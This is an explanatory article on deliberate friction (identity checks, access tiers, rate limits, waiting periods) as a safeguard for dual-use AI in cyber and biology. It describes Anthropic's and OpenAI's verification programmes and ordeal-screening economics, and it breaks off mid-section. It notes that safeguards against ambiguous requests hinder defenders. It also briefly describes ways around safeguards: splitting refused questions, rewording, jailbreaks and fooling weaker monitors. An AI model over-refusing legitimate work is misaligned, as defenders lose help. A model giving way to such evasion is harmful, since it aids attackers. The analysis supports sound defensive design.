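# Deliberate friction as a safeguard for dangerous AI capabilities

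## Why safeguards are meant to be easy, and what deliberate friction is

Deliberate friction is the extra time, effort, money or disclosure that a provider requires from users to reduce misuse of its service, while leaving access possible. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models increasingly rely on it where a model could help someone attack computer networks or make a biological weapon. Customers may have to prove who they are, explain what they want the model for, stay under a usage cap, or wait while someone reviews their application. For half a century, the advice in computer security has been close to the opposite, that a safeguard should require as little effort from its users as possible.

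### Two principles from 1975

The idea that safeguards should be easy to use goes back to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial on computers that many people shared to run programs and store files. Saltzer and Schroeder conceded that nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, and offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. The eighth, psychological acceptability, is that the interface should be so easy to use that users "routinely and automatically apply the protection mechanisms correctly". It should also match users' own picture of what they want to protect, because they will make errors if they must translate that picture into a very different technical language.

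Ease of use matters because a file lock that its owner sets wrongly, or forgets to set, protects nothing, however strong it is. Bishop, a computer scientist at the University of California, Davis, later put the principle in a shorter, stricter form: using the mechanism should be "at least as easy as not using it" (Bishop 2000). His wording compares using the safeguard with doing without it, which the 1975 text does not do, and that comparison matters a good deal for AI.

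After their eight principles, Saltzer and Schroeder discussed two more from the analysis of physical security, which they thought fit computers poorly. One is the work factor, which compares the work needed to get past a safeguard with the attacker's resources. Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. An intruder who has to type each one at a terminal, at say five seconds a try, needs about 26 days of nonstop typing to try them all, so four letters might be enough. An intruder with a computer that tries a million passwords per second needs less than half a second. The work factor of the same password therefore depends on who is attacking it.

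They cautioned that this calculation is often impossible. Many safeguards can't be defeated by trying every possible key. The attacker has to wait for a hardware failure or look for a programmer's mistake, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that takes. The work factor of an identity check on an AI service is also hard to calculate, because it is roughly the price of a stolen or borrowed identity, and no formula gives that price.

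Together, the two principles call for a safeguard that is easy for the user and hard for the attacker. A password does both because only the user knows it. An AI provider has no such secret. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner can have the same sort of account, use the same payment card and ask the same question, so any obstacle the provider adds affects them both. Saltzer and Schroeder described an early form of this problem when they wrote that the biggest complication in a shared system is that the intruder "may be an otherwise legitimate user".

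A second difference is whom the safeguard protects. The user of 1975 applied a safeguard to their own files, so a clumsy design led to mistakes. An identity check on an AI model protects other people from the user. The user can't really misapply the check but can abandon it, so the relevant comparison is Bishop's, with "not using it".

Deliberate friction is not necessarily bad design by the standards of the 1975 paper. Saltzer and Schroeder said that their principles were not absolute rules and "serve best as warnings". A design that violates one deserves careful review to make sure that the resulting trouble has been dealt with or is unimportant.

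Saltzer and Schroeder also described something very like deliberate friction. They were concerned about administrators with unchecked power over everyone's files. Outside computing, they observed, such power usually comes with a hurdle. A bank manager, for example, may pay out on a lost passbook only after advertising the loss in a newspaper. They called the computer equivalent a "prescript", a rule that a person must follow before getting access, which leaves room for human judgment about the need and makes abuse less attractive. The system might log the name of whoever changes an access list, delay the change for a day as a "cooling-off" period, or hold it until a second person requests the same change. They proposed prescripts mainly for changes to access lists, noted that every access could require one, and admitted that nobody had developed the idea very far.

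### Dual-use requests

Providers have difficulty deciding who should get access because the capabilities are dual-use, meaning useful for both protective and harmful purposes. A program that finds security holes helps both engineers who want to fix them and attackers who want to exploit them. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the U.S. government's AI Safety Institute, adopts the definition of these models in Executive Order 14110. The definition covers large general-purpose models that perform very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples include making it much easier for non-experts to produce biological or chemical weapons, and automating the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities.

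*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Vaccine designers need the answer, but so does anyone who wants to alter a virus so that it escapes the immune system. The provider can't tell from the wording which of them is asking, and users can easily make up an explanation. A provider that judges by content alone will therefore refuse some honest people and answer some dangerous ones. An attacker can exploit the second error by splitting a question that the model would refuse into a series of ordinary-looking ones.

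For cybersecurity, *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the same observation, that the same assistance can support both benign use and misuse, and concludes that refusing whole topics is not enough. It proposes examining the request more closely, weighing what it offers attackers against what it offers defenders. Wybitul instead wants the provider to learn something reliable about the person by asking for documents. His paper is a proposal and reports no trial of the scheme, but its case for friction is clear. When the request doesn't show whether the person is a virologist or a poisoner, a requirement that only the virologist can easily meet might help the provider tell them apart.

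### What counts as deliberate friction

Friction differs from a ban in that access must remain possible. If a developer withholds a model or stops developing it, customers can't get access, whatever they are willing to do.

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and many add a classifier, a separate program that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A refusal differs from friction because the user can't get the answer through patience or paperwork, although rewording the request sometimes works. The U.S. AI Safety Institute noted that models trained to decline harmful requests will often comply once an adversary reframes them. A refusal becomes friction when the provider offers a way to qualify for the answer. In Wybitul's design, the system declines borderline requests by default and tells the user which verification would unlock the answer.

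Plain inconvenience, such as a confusing form, a slow server, or a classifier that wrongly blocks a chemistry student, also slows people down, but nobody chose it to reduce misuse. A backlog of applications caused by too few reviewers is one borderline case. Nobody chose the length of the delay, and the people waiting can't tell whether it was intended, but the provider did choose to require a review, so the wait counts as deliberate friction.

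Deliberate friction depends on the provider running the model on computers it controls. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers that make up the trained model), run them and modify them, so the developer cannot check users or withdraw the model later. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026), a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, misuse of such models is harder to prevent and to trace.

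### Four instruments and four kinds of misuser

A misuser seeks a capability in order to do serious harm, while a legitimate user seeks the same capability for lawful work. Misusers differ greatly in persistence, knowledge and resources, so the same friction can stop some of them and not others. Four rough types illustrate this. The impulsive misuser acts on anger or a whim and may soon lose interest. The unskilled misuser is persistent but lacks knowledge, and so has the most to gain from a capable model. An organised group, such as a criminal gang, has money, several members and some patience. A state has all of these, as well as its own laboratories and intelligence services.

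**Know-your-customer checks (KYC)** verify who a customer is, and sometimes what they intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from the AI company Google DeepMind, traces the idea to banking, where governments require banks to vet customers to guard against money laundering and terrorist financing. It also cites gene synthesis, where American guidance recommends that companies selling made-to-order DNA confirm that a buyer belongs to the scientific community. The burden on customers is mainly disclosure. They disclose the information once, before or early in use, but the effect lasts because the provider can then connect a name to every later request.

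An identity check takes minutes for an honest user with a passport, and Wybitul puts the price of a standard check at under two dollars. He expects such checks to work chiefly by leaving a trail for investigators and by deterring people who don't want to leave one. That could plausibly stop impulsive misusers and unskilled ones who don't know how to get a false identity. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that a provider can revoke the access of people it catches trying to get around the safeguards. But an organised group can recruit someone whose documents will pass the check, and a state can issue the documents itself.

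**Tiered access** requires stronger proof of identity and purpose for more dangerous capabilities. Users must make the effort to provide it only when they want access to a higher tier, so most people never have to. In Wybitul's illustration for biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing technique CRISPR require an identity check, and detailed questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.

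A certificate is a much better filter than a passport, because a working virologist probably already has a certificate, while an unskilled misuser would need years of training to earn one. Tiers should also hinder an organised group that has no laboratory to vouch for it, but they do little against a state or a qualified insider who turns malicious.

Wybitul estimated, from usage data published by the AI developer Anthropic, that even a crude rule requiring verification for every pathogen-related query would affect only 0.85% of all queries. For a virologist, however, the rule could affect most of the working day.

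**Rate limits** cap how much one account may use a service in a given time. Users wait while they are using the service, and the more they want to do, the longer they wait. At ten tries a day, trying every four-letter password takes about 125 years, however fast the intruder's computer is. Rate limits hinder plans that need many requests, such as searching thousands of programs for security holes or rewording a refused request until the model answers it, but they hardly slow someone who needs only five good answers.

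The cap's effect also depends on the identity check behind it, since an organised group with a thousand accounts gets through the same list in 46 days. An unskilled misuser working alone, who needs many attempts and has one account, is the most likely to give up, while the cap would probably only inconvenience a state.

**Waiting periods** put a delay between asking for access and getting it. The user again loses time, but only once, before the first use, and the wait is the same whether they want one answer or ten thousand. The delay is mainly useful against impulsive misusers, since a week may be longer than the impulse lasts. It applies the "cooling-off" delay of 1975 to a customer instead of an administrator. Groups and states plan ahead and can apply early, so a delay alone barely hinders them. A reviewer who uses the interval to call the applicant's employer may catch some of them too,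 but because of the review rather than the delay. A week's wait also harms an honest security tester whose client is under attack today more than it harms a patient criminal.

### Filtering or displacement

By a strict standard, none of the four instruments is a safeguard. In a footnote, Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished protection from devices that only prevent mistakes, and wrote that devices a user can deliberately bypass "have little value in providing protection". A determined state can bypass all four. The work factor is a more forgiving standard because it allows a safeguard to be adequate against some attackers and useless against others, but it assumes that the attacker has no way around the safeguard.

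Users who are blocked or discouraged by a safeguard often move to an unguarded alternative instead of giving up, which is called displacement. An unguarded alternative is any other route to a similar capability that lacks the safeguard, such as an open-weight model, a less strict provider, or perhaps a hired expert. The U.S. AI Safety Institute observed that bad actors may already have tools that suit them better than an AI model does.

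Let V be the value of the guarded model to a person, F how much the friction reduces that value, and U the net value of the best unguarded alternative. The person accepts the friction if V − F is positive and larger than U. Otherwise they use the alternative if U is positive, and give up if it isn't. The provider can drive a misuser away from its own model by raising F, but this doesn't change U, and whether the misuser stops or moves to the alternative depends on U. Legitimate users make the same choice, with their own values of V, F and U. When does friction stop misusers, and when does it only send them, along with some legitimate users, to a model where nobody is checking?

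## What AI developers require before granting access

Anthropic and OpenAI both let verified customers use their models for security work that the models otherwise refuse. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) demonstrates how verification changes the response to a request for code to exploit a security flaw that was already public. With the standard GPT-5.5 model, either OpenAI's safeguards flagged the chat and showed the user how to get authorised, or the model itself refused. For a verified defender, the same model wrote the code and tested it on a practice server, but declined to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for specialists who had passed stronger checks, also built the live attack.

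### Anthropic's three tiers

The current rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* date from 6 October 2026. Before that, the programme had one level of access and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos, the more capable line that Anthropic first gave to a small group of organisations under Project Glasswing. Customers don't need to join for everyday work such as reviewing code, patching known flaws or sorting security alerts.

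In the table below, penetration testers are people who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, and a red team does the same while imitating a real attacker. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Phishing-resistant MFA uses a proof that a fake website can't capture, such as a hardware key. An API key is a long password that lets a customer's software call the model.

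| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Incident response, malware analysis, detection of attacks, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
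| Eligible plans | All paid plans | Enterprise and API | Enterprise and API |
| Evidence | Identity or business details; a description of the security work | The same, plus proof of experience in offensive testing | Business details, proof of authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
| Security controls | MFA; new API keys at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant MFA; new API keys at least every seven days; company accounts and devices; limits on outbound network traffic; background checks | All the Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
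| Approved users | No default limit, but an individual's access covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Data retention | Required, with some exemptions | Required, with some exemptions | Required, with some exemptions |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of high demand | None |

Applicants start in an online portal, where they choose to verify as a business or an individual. An individual needs a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A business also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Only an owner or administrator can submit a business application, and nobody can edit or cancel it afterwards.

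Red Team Access involves the most paperwork. A company with its own red team has to document its security programme, for instance with a current security certificate or a paid bug bounty (a standing offer of rewards for reported flaws) that has run for at least a year. It must also name the team and its leader, estimate the headcount, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. To show that the team is competent, it can provide professional certifications, published research or a redacted test report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

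Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in depth with the US government. Running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify an operator, and Anthropic directs most operators to Defense Access. An organisation that applies for an upper tier but qualifies for a lower one gets the lower one while it waits.

By default, members of the programme must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have a retention exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally without data retention. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control.

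On most business products, approval takes effect only once an administrator assigns the access to particular people or projects. In Claude Console, which Anthropic's API customers use, every administrator counts towards the user limit. If an organisation exceeds that limit, all its projects lose the access until the organisation is back within the limit. Console projects with Red Team or Specialized Access must also have API keys turned off altogether, which is stricter than the table suggests.

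Defense Access will adopt similar rules on 15 December 2026, when it will start requiring phishing-resistant MFA and stop allowing static or long-lived API keys. Anthropic recommends that customers switch to a system that verifies their software's identity and issues it short-lived credentials.

A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days. Anthropic suggests doing so if circumstances have changed or the applicant has stronger evidence. Anthropic can later narrow or withdraw approved access if it sees activity that violates its policies. Some activities are prohibited in every tier, including extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops responding) and the mass destruction of data.

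Membership covers only work on an organisation's own systems, along with independent bug bounty research. Security work for customers needs a second approval, and each service or product needs its own. Anthropic accepts applications for two arrangements:

- In a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and review the results before the customer gets them.
- In a constrained product, customers use a defensive tool built on the model, but can't direct the model or see its raw output.

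Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt Claude Mythos 5 freely. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a malicious user with direct access can try to steer the model towards harm, which is much harder for someone who receives only a finished patch or a security alert.

### OpenAI, from identity checks to hardware keys

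OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) presents the programme as a way to reduce friction for defenders, because safeguards against ambiguous dual-use requests had been hindering legitimate work. Individuals could pass an automated identity check to face fewer blocks. Researchers and teams who wanted still more permissive models could express interest in an invite-only programme.

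On 14 April OpenAI added further tiers, which required more verification for access to more capability. Members of the highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses less security work and can analyse compiled software without its source code. OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It wanted to use objective criteria and automated checks because it didn't think it was practical or appropriate to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves". In *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), the news outlet Axios contrasted this with Anthropic's approach at the time, which gave only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview.

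OpenAI next tightened account security. An identity check at sign-up achieves little if someone else can later steal the verified account. From 1 June, OpenAI required individuals using the most permissive models to turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text. Organisations could instead attest that their own login system resisted phishing.

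On 10 August OpenAI introduced the two tiers it still uses. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as incident response and malware analysis. Daybreak Red is for authorised penetration testing and exploit research, and adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models fulfil advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0% of them. Blue access made almost no difference on these requests for the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed 2.0% with it and 1.5% with ordinary access.

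The same announcement required every individual member to have a hardware security key from 1 September. This small device stores a passkey, a login credential that an attacker can't copy or capture through a fake website. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, members without a key would keep ChatGPT but return to standard model access. OpenAI's instructions to existing members first repeated the September date but later gave them until 1 October.

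Individuals can currently apply only for Blue, apart from a few existing exceptions, while organisations can apply for both tiers. Applicants must be at least 18, and the programme isn't available in every region. OpenAI reduces refusals for Blue members on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but keeps its standard safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 models, where reduced refusals require Red. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires further approval on top of Red.

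Organisations follow a separate path, which OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes:

1. The organisation fills in an intake form.
2. Persona, an identity-verification company, emails the organisation's contact to verify the business.
3. OpenAI carries out its own checks and decides whether the organisation is eligible for Blue, Red or both.
4. An administrator turns on access for particular employees or projects.
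5. The team tests the access and starts with a small defensive task.

Organisations with Red must enforce single sign-on, so that employees reach the service only through the company's own login. By default, software can connect to GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses on an approved list. Employees who sign in to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, through ChatGPT must also switch on the Daybreak setting, which is off by default, before making a request.

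### Z.ai's partner access

Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, used tiered access for GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills. On 14 August 2026 it announced that only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments, and that it would withhold the weights (the model's parameters) from the public for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* adds that the company reserved sensitive exploit features for vetted partners.

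Z.ai's own model page, *GLM-5.3*, now describes the model as open-weight, so partner access could control who used it only before the release.

### Proposals for biology

The access schemes for biology mostly cover specialised tools, such as models that design proteins. In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological threats, published a framework for managed access to biological AI tools. Under managed access, a developer sets conditions on who can use a tool, in proportion to the harm it could do. This gives developers an option between releasing a risky tool to everyone and keeping it to themselves.

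*Know Your Scientist* (2026) borrows more directly from the customer checks that banks carry out. It has three tiers, but they are layers of checking and not levels of access that a user climbs, as at Anthropic:

- **Institutional vouching.** A university or other research institution vouches for its own scientists and takes responsibility for vetting them.
- **Output screening.** The provider compares the sequences that the tool produces with known ones and looks for signs of a dangerous function.
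- **Behavioural monitoring.** The provider looks for patterns of use that don't fit the research a scientist has declared.

The scheme relies on people and institutions because nobody can reliably predict what a new biological sequence will do. A filter that looks for known dangers could miss a new one. A scientist at a university may have little to do to get access, since their employer already knows who they are, but someone who works alone has to find an institution willing to vouch for them.

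NTI's framework and *Know Your Scientist* are proposals that developers are free to ignore. The existing cyber programmes don't give biologists wider access to biology capabilities. Anthropic keeps its safeguards for research biology in every tier of the Cyber Verification Program, so a virologist who passed its identity check would still face them. OpenAI restricts Daybreak to authorised cybersecurity work.

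### Usage caps and waiting times

Anthropic limits the use of Mythos through its ordinary subscription rules. Pro customers can use Mythos only with usage credits. On the larger Max and Ultra plans, Mythos and Fable together can take up to half of the weekly allowance, after which customers can switch to another model or continue with credits. The same rules apply to Fable, which needs no cyber verification, so they look more like a way to manage demand than a safeguard against misuse. Someone intent on misuse could also pay for more usage.

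OpenAI's organisational customers can run into usage or budget limits as well. OpenAI also warns approved members that its safety systems may still block, slow or reroute a request that appears risky, so a member may get an answer from a fallback model instead of the one they chose.

At both companies, the wait for a first approval comes from review. Anthropic's targets range from two days for Defense Access to no set time for Specialized Access, and its queue for Red Team Access has grown with demand. OpenAI gives no target. It says the identity check may be quick, but the final timing depends on the wider review and account setup. Some customers wait again after approval. For example, those who reach Mythos through an outside cloud company get it about five business days later. Neither company's rules include a mandatory cooling-off period for every new applicant.

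Fixed delays do exist elsewhere in the process. Anthropic's seven-day rule applies only after a rejection and slows down anyone who keeps resubmitting an application with altered details. OpenAI imposes a 48-hour "security waiting period" on members who have lost their sign-in methods and use a recovery key to get back into an account. That delay is clearly intentional, but it protects existing accounts and doesn't slow new applicants. Z.ai's two-week delay was also intentional, but it applied to a model's public release, not to individual applications.

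### An independent bug hunter

Suppose a freelance bug hunter earns her living from rewards that companies pay for reports of security holes. She has no employer or registered business, and she wants a model to help her confirm that the flaws she finds are real.

At Anthropic, she can apply only for Defense Access. She needs an eligible paid plan, the cheapest of which is Pro. In the portal, she chooses to verify as an individual, shows her passport, perhaps takes a selfie, describes her work and accepts the terms. Anthropic aims to reply within two days. If it approves her, the access turns on automatically and covers only her.

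Her bounty work counts as internal use if she works independently and follows the rules of Anthropic's programme. If a company hires her to test its systems, she needs the separate approval for client work. Defense Access lets her check a suspected flaw, but developing exploits requires Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals. To get it, she would have to join or register an organisation and meet the tier's requirements.

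At OpenAI the security setup comes first. OpenAI sends individual applicants through these steps:

1. She signs in to the application page with an eligible paid account.
2. She registers at least two secure sign-in methods, including a physical hardware key.
3. She saves her recovery keys. OpenAI signs her out of all her devices, and she signs in again with a passkey or security key.
4. She verifies her identity. Biometric Update describes a government ID check, other customer checks, and signals such as the condition of her device.
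5. She chooses which hardware key to use for Daybreak, which is a separate step from registering it for sign-in.
6. She checks whether OpenAI has approved her.

She must buy the key if she doesn't already own one. In April, Axios' *OpenAI gives users option to ditch passwords* (2026) reported a discounted price of $68 for a pair, down from $126. She can use another brand of key, but not a passkey on her phone. OpenAI accepts only keys that have a current certification and can prove which model they are.

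Completing the steps doesn't guarantee approval. If verification fails, the site may offer her another attempt, but customer support can't overturn the result or explain the checks behind it. If it succeeds, she gets Blue, which lets her use GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals on systems that she owns or has explicit permission to test. A company's published bounty rules would presumably count as permission for the systems they cover.

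A user can lose access by turning off Advanced Account Security or by no longer having a qualifying key on the account, and then has to verify their identity again. A user who loses every sign-in method and all their recovery keys may permanently lose the account. OpenAI has also withdrawn access from some individual Blue members while correcting a technical error in its verification process. They have to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access.

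### A small penetration-testing firm

Another example is a firm with four testers that has been in business for two years. Nearly all its income comes from breaking into clients' systems at their request, and Defense Access wouldn't cover that work. The firm therefore applies to Anthropic for Red Team Access. It must use an Enterprise or API account because the cheaper Team plan doesn't qualify.

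One piece of evidence can be enough for a testing firm. It could be a recognised testing accreditation, full membership of an international association of incident-response teams, or a recent credit in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The evidence must be in the firm's own name, so a credit that a tester earned personally doesn't count. A small firm without any of these can still apply if it has all of the following:

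- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certifications in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past twelve months

This firm is old enough and has enough staff. If only one of its four testers holds a certificate, another must earn one before the firm can use this route. The firm must also attest to the security controls in the table, including background checks and company-controlled devices. Even complete evidence doesn't guarantee approval.

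Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access in two weeks but is currently taking longer. The firm may get Defense Access in the meantime. It then needs separate approval for client work, most likely as a managed service. In that application, it explains who operates the model and what clients receive, and names a security contact and a company officer who signs off. Anthropic aims to review this application in about one week. If the firm submits the two applications one after the other, it should expect to wait at least three weeks before it can use Red Team Access for a client.

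OpenAI offers Red for authorised penetration testing. A firm that sells penetration tests can apply as an organisation, which requires an intake form and business verification. OpenAI lets members test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorisation, but it restricts Daybreak to internal security work, and its onboarding guide says that this excludes "externally offered security services". On a plain reading, the firm could use Daybreak to secure its own network but not to carry out the tests it sells.

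The remaining route is the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, for companies that want to offer cybersecurity products and services built with OpenAI's models. An interested company can fill in a form describing what its customers need and what it hopes to deliver. OpenAI says in *Become a Daybreak partner* that it will use the answers to assess candidates for a future phase, and that submitting the form guarantees neither participation nor access.

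## The case that friction filters out misusers

The main argument for putting a bug hunter or a small testing firm through these steps is that a provider can refuse fewer people and prevent more misuse if it knows who is asking. If it judges only the request, it has to refuse more people to prevent more misuse.

### Checking the person as well as the request

To help honest users, Wybitul proposes that the provider ask for verification only where the model would otherwise have refused. A virologist who gets a refusal today could still accept it, or could complete verification and get an answer. Wybitul calls this "a strict improvement over the status quo", and for the virologist it clearly is, because she can ignore the new option. He argues separately that safety need not suffer if the requirements are strict enough to deter nearly all adversaries. That condition is important because any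 misuser who passes gets help that the model used to refuse.

To stop dangerous users, the provider must also require verification for questions that the model currently answers. Attackers who split a forbidden question into ordinary-looking ones would then need what Wybitul calls "legitimate credentials rather than clever prompting". He concedes that this would burden honest users even if the system worked perfectly, and suggests that providers try it on some users first and measure the burden. He thinks the burden is already justified in pathogen biology. He compares the 0.85% of queries that his crude rule would affect with the roughly 0.5% that one existing kind of safety classifier already refuses by mistake.

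The scheme needs experts to break a dangerous project into pieces of knowledge and decide which ones to restrict. Wybitul takes some encouragement from the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose lists cover the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves. But he accepts that some harmful projects may consist entirely of knowledge that honest researchers need. Restricting that knowledge would then inconvenience a whole field. He also expects classifiers to make mistakes, so he proposes a milder response to doubtful cases, in which the system writes the answer but logs and reviews the exchange before showing the answer to the user.

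Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* starts from how societies already prevent violence. Police can make an attack impossible by intercepting it, and the threat of prison makes attacking unappealing to most people. Capable AI could weaken both protections, because it might give one person the expertise and labour that an attack used to require, and perhaps help that person avoid detection. The paper therefore proposes making it "difficult or unappealing" for bad actors to access a model's dangerous capabilities. Difficulty corresponds roughly to the work factor. Making access unappealing is a separate aim, and even an identity check that is easy to pass can serve it, because the check leaves a trail.

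The DeepMind paper suggests that a developer first decide which uses deserve access, then ask applicants for a statement of intended use. The developer could check applicants' names against lists of known terrorists and read their past queries for warning signs. It could give approved users a separate version of the model, or it could give everyone the same model and check permissions only when somebody tries to use a dual-use capability. With the permission check, most customers would never notice any friction. The paper describes the check as an extra layer that "simple jailbreaking cannot bypass". A jailbreak is a prompt worded to make a model ignore its training to refuse, and it can't add an account to a list of approved users. The check still depends on recognising the request as dual-use, though, and Wybitul notes that attackers can exploit a detector that is less capable than the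 model it monitors.

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes a similar case on grounds of national security. It proposes keeping safeguards on for new anonymous accounts and lifting them for enterprise customers, so that scientists such as virologists can work once a provider has verified them. Misusers "would need to bypass stringent identity verification processes". The paper recommends combining several imperfect measures instead of relying on any one, so that a person who gets past the identity check may still run into a classifier or a human reviewer. On this view, a check that a state can defeat is still useful if it stops some weaker attackers and the other layers don't all fail against the same people.

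These are arguments about how checks ought to work, and none of the three papers reports a trial in which a check kept misusers out of an AI service. Economists do have a theory of when obstacles sort people correctly, along with some field evidence.

### Screening by ordeal

Governments that give money to people in need face a problem much like the AI provider's. They can't observe need directly, and people who aren't in need can pretend. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) proposed in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* that a deliberate burden could help. They called it an "ordeal", meaning a burden that people must bear to qualify for a benefit but that does nobody any good in itself. Eyal and Herlitz, who write about ordeals in health care, give long waits, travel and form-filling as examples.

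Nichols and Zeckhauser illustrated the idea with two people who are both eligible for a benefit. One would gain 100 units of well-being from it and the other only 10. If qualifying reduces each person's well-being by 11 units, the first still gains 89 and applies, while the second would lose 1 and doesn't apply. The ordeal wastes 11 units of the needier person's well-being, but it saves the government a payment that would have done little good.

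The burden in this example is the same for both people, and it sorts them correctly because the person the government most wants to help also gains the most from the benefit. That often isn't true of AI models. An extortion gang may expect to make far more from a hacking model than an honest bug hunter does, so an equal burden could drive away the bug hunter and leave the gang. The invented figures below compare a long form, which imposes a burden of 25 units on every applicant, with a requirement to give a real name.

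| Applicant | Value of access | Left after a long form | Cost of giving a real name | Left after giving a name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug hunter | 20 | −5 | 2 | 18 |
| Bored vandal | 10 | −15 | 15 | −5 |
| Extortion gang | 200 | 175 | 250 | −50 |

Only the gang would get through the long form, but a name requirement would keep out everyone except the bug hunter, because the burden of giving a name depends on what the person does next. An honest customer loses a few minutes and some privacy. A misuser also faces an expected punishment, which is the chance that investigators will trace the crime multiplied by the severity of the punishment. This matches the general condition in Nichols and Zeckhauser's paper that restrictions must impose "substantially greater costs on impostors than on intended recipients".

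The advantage disappears if misusers can avoid the extra burden. If the gang can buy a usable identity for 40 units, the name requirement costs it 40 instead of 250, so it applies. The burden then falls mainly on the vandal, who doesn't know where to buy an identity. Professional certificates may be harder to get around, because they take years of training to earn. A waiting period is more like the long form, because everyone loses the same number of days.

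A well-chosen restriction can even leave honest people better off. Nichols and Zeckhauser showed this with an example in which a high earner makes 2 for each unit of effort and a low earner makes 1. The government wants to move money from the high earner to the low earner but can see only their incomes, so the high earner could work less and pose as poor. If the low earner may earn as much as she likes, she chooses 4.375, and the government can give her at most 1.25 before the high earner is tempted to pose as poor. If recipients may earn no more than 3.6, posing becomes less attractive, and the government can raise the payment to 1.575. The larger payment more than compensates the low earner for the limit on her earnings.

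The limit works because it hurts a high earner posing as poor much more than it hurts a real low earner. With the payment held at 1.25, lowering the limit to 3.6 would reduce the high earner's well-being about five times as much as the low earner's, under the utility functions Nichols and Zeckhauser used.

AI developers make a similar trade when they offer verified customers more help. OpenAI could hardly give everyone the specialised cyber model that it reserves for customers who pass the Red checks. A security tester who passes them may well think the access is worth the paperwork.

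Restrictions that sort people well on average can still be wrong for particular people. Nichols and Zeckhauser discussed a girl with viral encephalitis. The American Medicaid programme would pay for her care only in hospital, although she preferred to be at home and hospital care cost substantially more. President Reagan had the requirement waived for her. Nichols and Zeckhauser did not object to the exception, but thought the rule might still be sensible, since most seriously ill people would rather be in hospital and less ill people would not. They expected any workable set of restrictions to let in some impostors and shut out some of the people it was meant for.

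### Tests in Indonesia and the United States

The largest test of these ideas described here was in Indonesia, where Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (*Self-Targeting*, 2014) worked with the government on a programme that paid very poor families an average of $130 a year for six years. The programme assessed poverty with about 30 questions on easily observed things, such as the roof of the house or whether the family owned a motorbike. This assessment was fairly noisy. Even the poorest households rarely had more than a 40% chance of passing, while some households with more than twice the target level of consumption had a 5 to 10% chance.

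The researchers randomly divided 400 villages into two equal groups. In one group, government officials followed their usual procedure of listing likely candidates, visiting them at home and enrolling whoever passed. In the other, families had to travel to a registration site, wait in line and answer the questions there. The trip and the wait cost an average of $1.70 in money and lost time. Beforehand, a survey firm had recorded what nearly 4,000 households consumed, so the researchers could see how poor the enrolled families were.

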